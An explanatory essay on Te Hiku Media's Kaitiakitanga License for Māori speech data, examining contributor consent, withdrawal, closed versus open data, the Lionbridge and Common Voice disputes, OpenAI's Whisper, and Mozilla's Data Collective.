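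The licence that now covers the recordings is hard to date. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* quotes a version from 2021, but the first may be older. The App Store listing for Te Hiku's Kōrero Māori app places all recordings gathered through the project under this licence, presumably including those from 2018. Contributors that year apparently agreed to guardianship and to keeping their own audio, but they may never have seen the more detailed rules that apply now.

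### The Kaitiakitanga License

Te Hiku calls its licence the Kaitiakitanga License. *Tiaki* means to guard or care for, and *kaitiakitanga* is the duty of a guardian. New Zealanders often see the word in environmental law, where it refers to caring for natural resources.

Under the licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of the data, not its owner. The same rule covers tools made from the data. This matters because a company with a copy of the speech recogniser could do a lot without access to the recordings.

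Decisions about use follow *tikanga* (Māori custom and protocol) and must respect the *mana* (authority and standing) of the people the data comes from. Outsiders have to ask to use the data, and Jones told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku judges proposals using a framework based on its values and principles. Data scientists who join the project from outside the community also have to ask, and the station has let some go because they "just want access to our data".

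Any benefit from the data must go back to its source. Te Hiku reinvests that benefit in its own vision and mission rather than paying it to contributors as a royalty. Its mission is to spread the Māori language unique to the Far North, but contributors to Kōrero Māori came from around the country. A contributor from Southland might gain from better te reo software but has no obvious claim on the proceeds.

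Te Hiku also refuses to release the data openly. It reasons that most indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology, so a free release would mainly help organisations that already have engineers and computers. The recording app, however, is open-source, so other communities can copy the method without getting the recordings.

The station calls the text a "living license" that it will change as needed, and it has written versions for different products. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, people who upload an interview to Kaituhi, Te Hiku Media's transcription tool, remain guardians of the interview, but they may not use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that rule, a company could run thousands of hours of te reo broadcasts through Kaituhi and train a competing model on the transcripts.

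Te Hiku's terms for Rongo, its pronunciation app, show most clearly what an individual speaker hands over. Recordings stay on the phone unless the speaker chooses to share them. If they do, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of the recordings, their scores from the app and data on the speaker's progress, and may use this material to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation.

The Rongo terms don't explain how to withdraw a recording. The same gap would matter more for Kōrero Māori, because people who "still own" their audio might reasonably expect to be able to withdraw it. According to its App Store listing, the Kōrero Māori app doesn't link users' content to their identities. This protects their privacy but may make it hard for Te Hiku to find all of one person's recordings if they asked to withdraw them. Deleting a recording also wouldn't remove its influence from a model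 already trained on it.

### Whose consent?

The Pulitzer Center describes Te Hiku's rules as a way to stop people using Māori data without "the community's consent". The phrase could mean that each speaker gave permission, that groups endorsed the project by taking part, or that the community keeps control over new uses.

There is fairly good evidence that contributors individually gave permission. They chose to visit the site and save each recording, which an adult who knew what the project was for could hardly have done by accident. But the team also wanted children's voices, and it doesn't seem to have published how parents gave permission.

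By entering the competition, a kapa haka troupe publicly backed the project. This is good evidence that people trusted Te Hiku, but a troupe can't consent for a member who would rather not take part, and it has no mandate to speak for an iwi.

Control over new uses is harder to share, because somebody has to decide about uses that nobody had thought of in March 2018. So far, Te Hiku has made those decisions. It later used about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings to help repair a newer model, and Leoni and colleagues don't mention going back to the speakers. Few speakers would have minded, since the purpose had hardly changed.

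A request from Apple would be a harder case. In *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023), Jones said that the communities data came from should decide whether anyone uses it, and for what. But Te Hiku has not published a procedure for asking contributors about such a request, and unless it created one, it would be deciding for them.

### Lionbridge and Common Voice

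Within months of the campaign, the American translation company Lionbridge was offering US$45 an hour for Māori speech. In August, 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational's forays* (2018) reported that the company wanted to pay te reo speakers to help develop speech recognition. Te Hiku publicly refused to support this.

Lionbridge would have had each speaker's permission and would have paid them. Its offer was better than the campaign's on pay, since most of Te Hiku's contributors received no money. At US$45 per hour of finished audio, 310 hours would have cost Lionbridge about US$14,000.

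Te Hiku objected to what Jones expected Lionbridge to do next, which was to translate apps into indigenous languages and sell them back to the people who spoke those languages. Mahelona called it "the icing on the cake of colonisation". Lionbridge replied that technology often ignored minority languages, that its work would help secure the future of te reo, and that it completely opposed cultural appropriation. Jones doubted that the company understood Māori principles or cared about them. 1News doesn't report what rights the speakers would have signed away.

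Not every Māori expert took Te Hiku's side. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, the Māori ethicist Taiuru praised the station's work but pointed out that it had a conflict of interest because it was competing with Lionbridge to digitise the language. Taiuru argued that te reo belongs to no single person or iwi and that people want it used everywhere. Only one of the ten criteria in Taiuru's definition of digital colonisation could apply to the dispute. It concerns people who digitise indigenous material without explaining the risks, and Taiuru thought it could apply to Te Hiku as well as to Lionbridge.

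Taiuru was also uneasy about recording voices at all. In a traditional story, Māui traps the voice of his aunt Hine-Roriki in a calabash, uses it to call her wind and refuses to give it back. Taiuru takes this to mean that people who let someone record their voice lose control of it. The warning is fair for any collection, even one whose guardian behaves well.

Te Hiku also declined Mozilla's request to add the Kōrero Māori recordings to Common Voice, even though Mozilla had made the free software behind Te Hiku's first model. Common Voice is a Mozilla project in which volunteers read sentences aloud, much as they did on koreromaori.com.

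Common Voice publishes its recordings under CC0, a legal tool that waives rights so that anyone can use a work for any purpose. If Te Hiku had agreed to contribute its recordings, Lionbridge could have downloaded them for free. Kelly Davis, who led Mozilla's machine learning group, came to agree with Te Hiku's decision not to contribute them.

Te Hiku had told contributors that they still owned their audio, so publishing the data would have meant giving away recordings of other people. That differs from programmers publishing their own code, so keeping the data closed was not necessarily ungenerous, even though Te Hiku built its model with free software.

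### What are the objections to keeping the recordings closed?

Closed data is difficult for outsiders to check or build on. Independent researchers can't count the speakers, listen to the recordings that reviewers rejected, or retrain the model to see whether they get the same error rate. Duncan and colleagues defend keeping their test set private by saying that they described their methods and that the data is for the language community. They add that people working on Māori speech recognition contact them to share tools and benchmarks.

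Access by request can work, as it did for the Cook Islands researchers who built on Te Hiku's model. It works less well for checking claims, because critics are less likely than partners to get access. Te Hiku could solve much of this problem by letting independent researchers run tests on its computers without taking a copy.

A second problem is that, as the Pulitzer Center reported in 2022, it is uncertain whether anyone could enforce the licence. A foreign court might struggle to decide whether a company had respected somebody's mana. Researchers at the University of Auckland, in *Hey, Siri* (2022), supported involving communities in this way but wrote that "we do not yet know if it will work". For now, the best protection is that Te Hiku has not published the recordings, so a company that wants them has to ask, and Te Hiku can refuse or insist on a contract.

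The Pulitzer Center also reported that no organisation except Te Hiku had used the licence by then. This seems to conflict with *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, an undated post from the Service Innovation Lab, a New Zealand government team. The Lab obtained Te Hiku's permission to make the licence its default for content based on Māori knowledge. The Lab was applying the licence to its own material, so perhaps the Pulitzer Center meant that no outside organisation had obtained Te Hiku's data under it.

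The prize may also have weakened people's consent. The money was too little to tempt most people, but someone whose teammates badly wanted to win might have found it awkward to refuse. This was probably a minor problem, since contributors read supplied sentences rather than talking about their lives. It would be more serious for teenagers, or for anyone who didn't realise that the recordings would be kept after the contest.

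The objection I̶ ̶f̶i̶n̶d̶ hardest to answer is that one broadcaster decides for speakers from many iwi.

Te Hiku answers to five Far North iwi, and a contributor from elsewhere has no say in who runs it. But contributors knew which station they were helping, and other groups are free to make their own collections. University of Waikato researchers have done so for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They built a synthetic voice from less than eight hours of recordings of one speaker, according to *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026). But a speech recogniser needs many more voices, so a small iwi could not easily repeat Kōrero Māori.

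In late October 2025, Jones told an Indigenous business forum that "each community must maintain control of its data", as Harley reported. Taken literally, this would give Waikato speakers a say over the recordings of Waikato voices in Te Hiku's collection. Te Hiku doesn't seem to have published a way for other iwi to exercise that control.

### Whisper and te reo from the web

A company may not need Te Hiku's permission if it can find enough te reo online. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran reports that the audio included 1,381 hours of te reo, more than four times what the campaign had collected.

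Te Hiku responded early the next year with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), which asked why Whisper had received so little attention when artists' complaints about image generators were widespread. Willison (2023), a technology blogger, picked out its main questions: where the developers got indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result.

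In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell proposed working with Māori on how developers could use their data, and retraining Whisper without te reo. Sanchit Gandhi replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because it had released the models but not the training data. Gandhi suggested a workaround that stops Whisper from ever choosing Māori as the language of a transcript. This doesn't remove what the model learned, and everyone who runs a copy would have to apply it separately. Mahelona explained that Te Hiku wanted to know what OpenAI's data was and how the company had obtained it, and wasn't asking for the data itself.

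Chandran describes the rights over scraped data as a legal grey area. OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's request for comment. Taiuru, who had earlier written that no one could colonise te reo, warned that indigenous peoples without control of their data would "simply be re-colonised".

The Kaitiakitanga License can't prevent this kind of training because the companies never agree to it. That weakens the case for closed data if the aim is to keep te reo out of commercial models, but contributors can still expect Te Hiku to keep its promise not to hand over their recordings. Duncan and colleagues write that data sovereignty, a people's control over its own data, also obliges Te Hiku to use only data collected with proper permission.

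### The licence and its alternatives in 2026

Te Hiku still offers the Kōrero Māori app, and the licence remains a work in progress. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022, updated October 2023) reports growing interest and says the station gives priority to requests from indigenous communities and their supporters. It links to a guide for groups that want to write their own licence. They need the station's approval to copy Te Hiku's, which is under copyright.

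Mozilla has moved towards Te Hiku's position without giving up its own. In 2021 it began exploring a licence that would give language communities more control, and in November 2025 it launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a separate platform for sharing datasets. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared* (2025) explains that communities keep their rights, set the terms of use and may charge a fee. According to Mozilla Data Collective, communities can write their own licence and restrict who downloads the data, and a contract binds those who get access.

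Since May 2026 they have also been able to approve or reject each person who asks for a dataset (Mozilla Foundation, 2026). By then, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* confirms that Common Voice itself still uses CC0.

A community in Te Hiku's position could therefore now use Mozilla's platform without making its recordings public. The contracts and individual approvals would make the community's terms easier to enforce than a licence posted online, although someone could still pass on a copy. Mozilla didn't name Te Hiku as a participant in either announcement.
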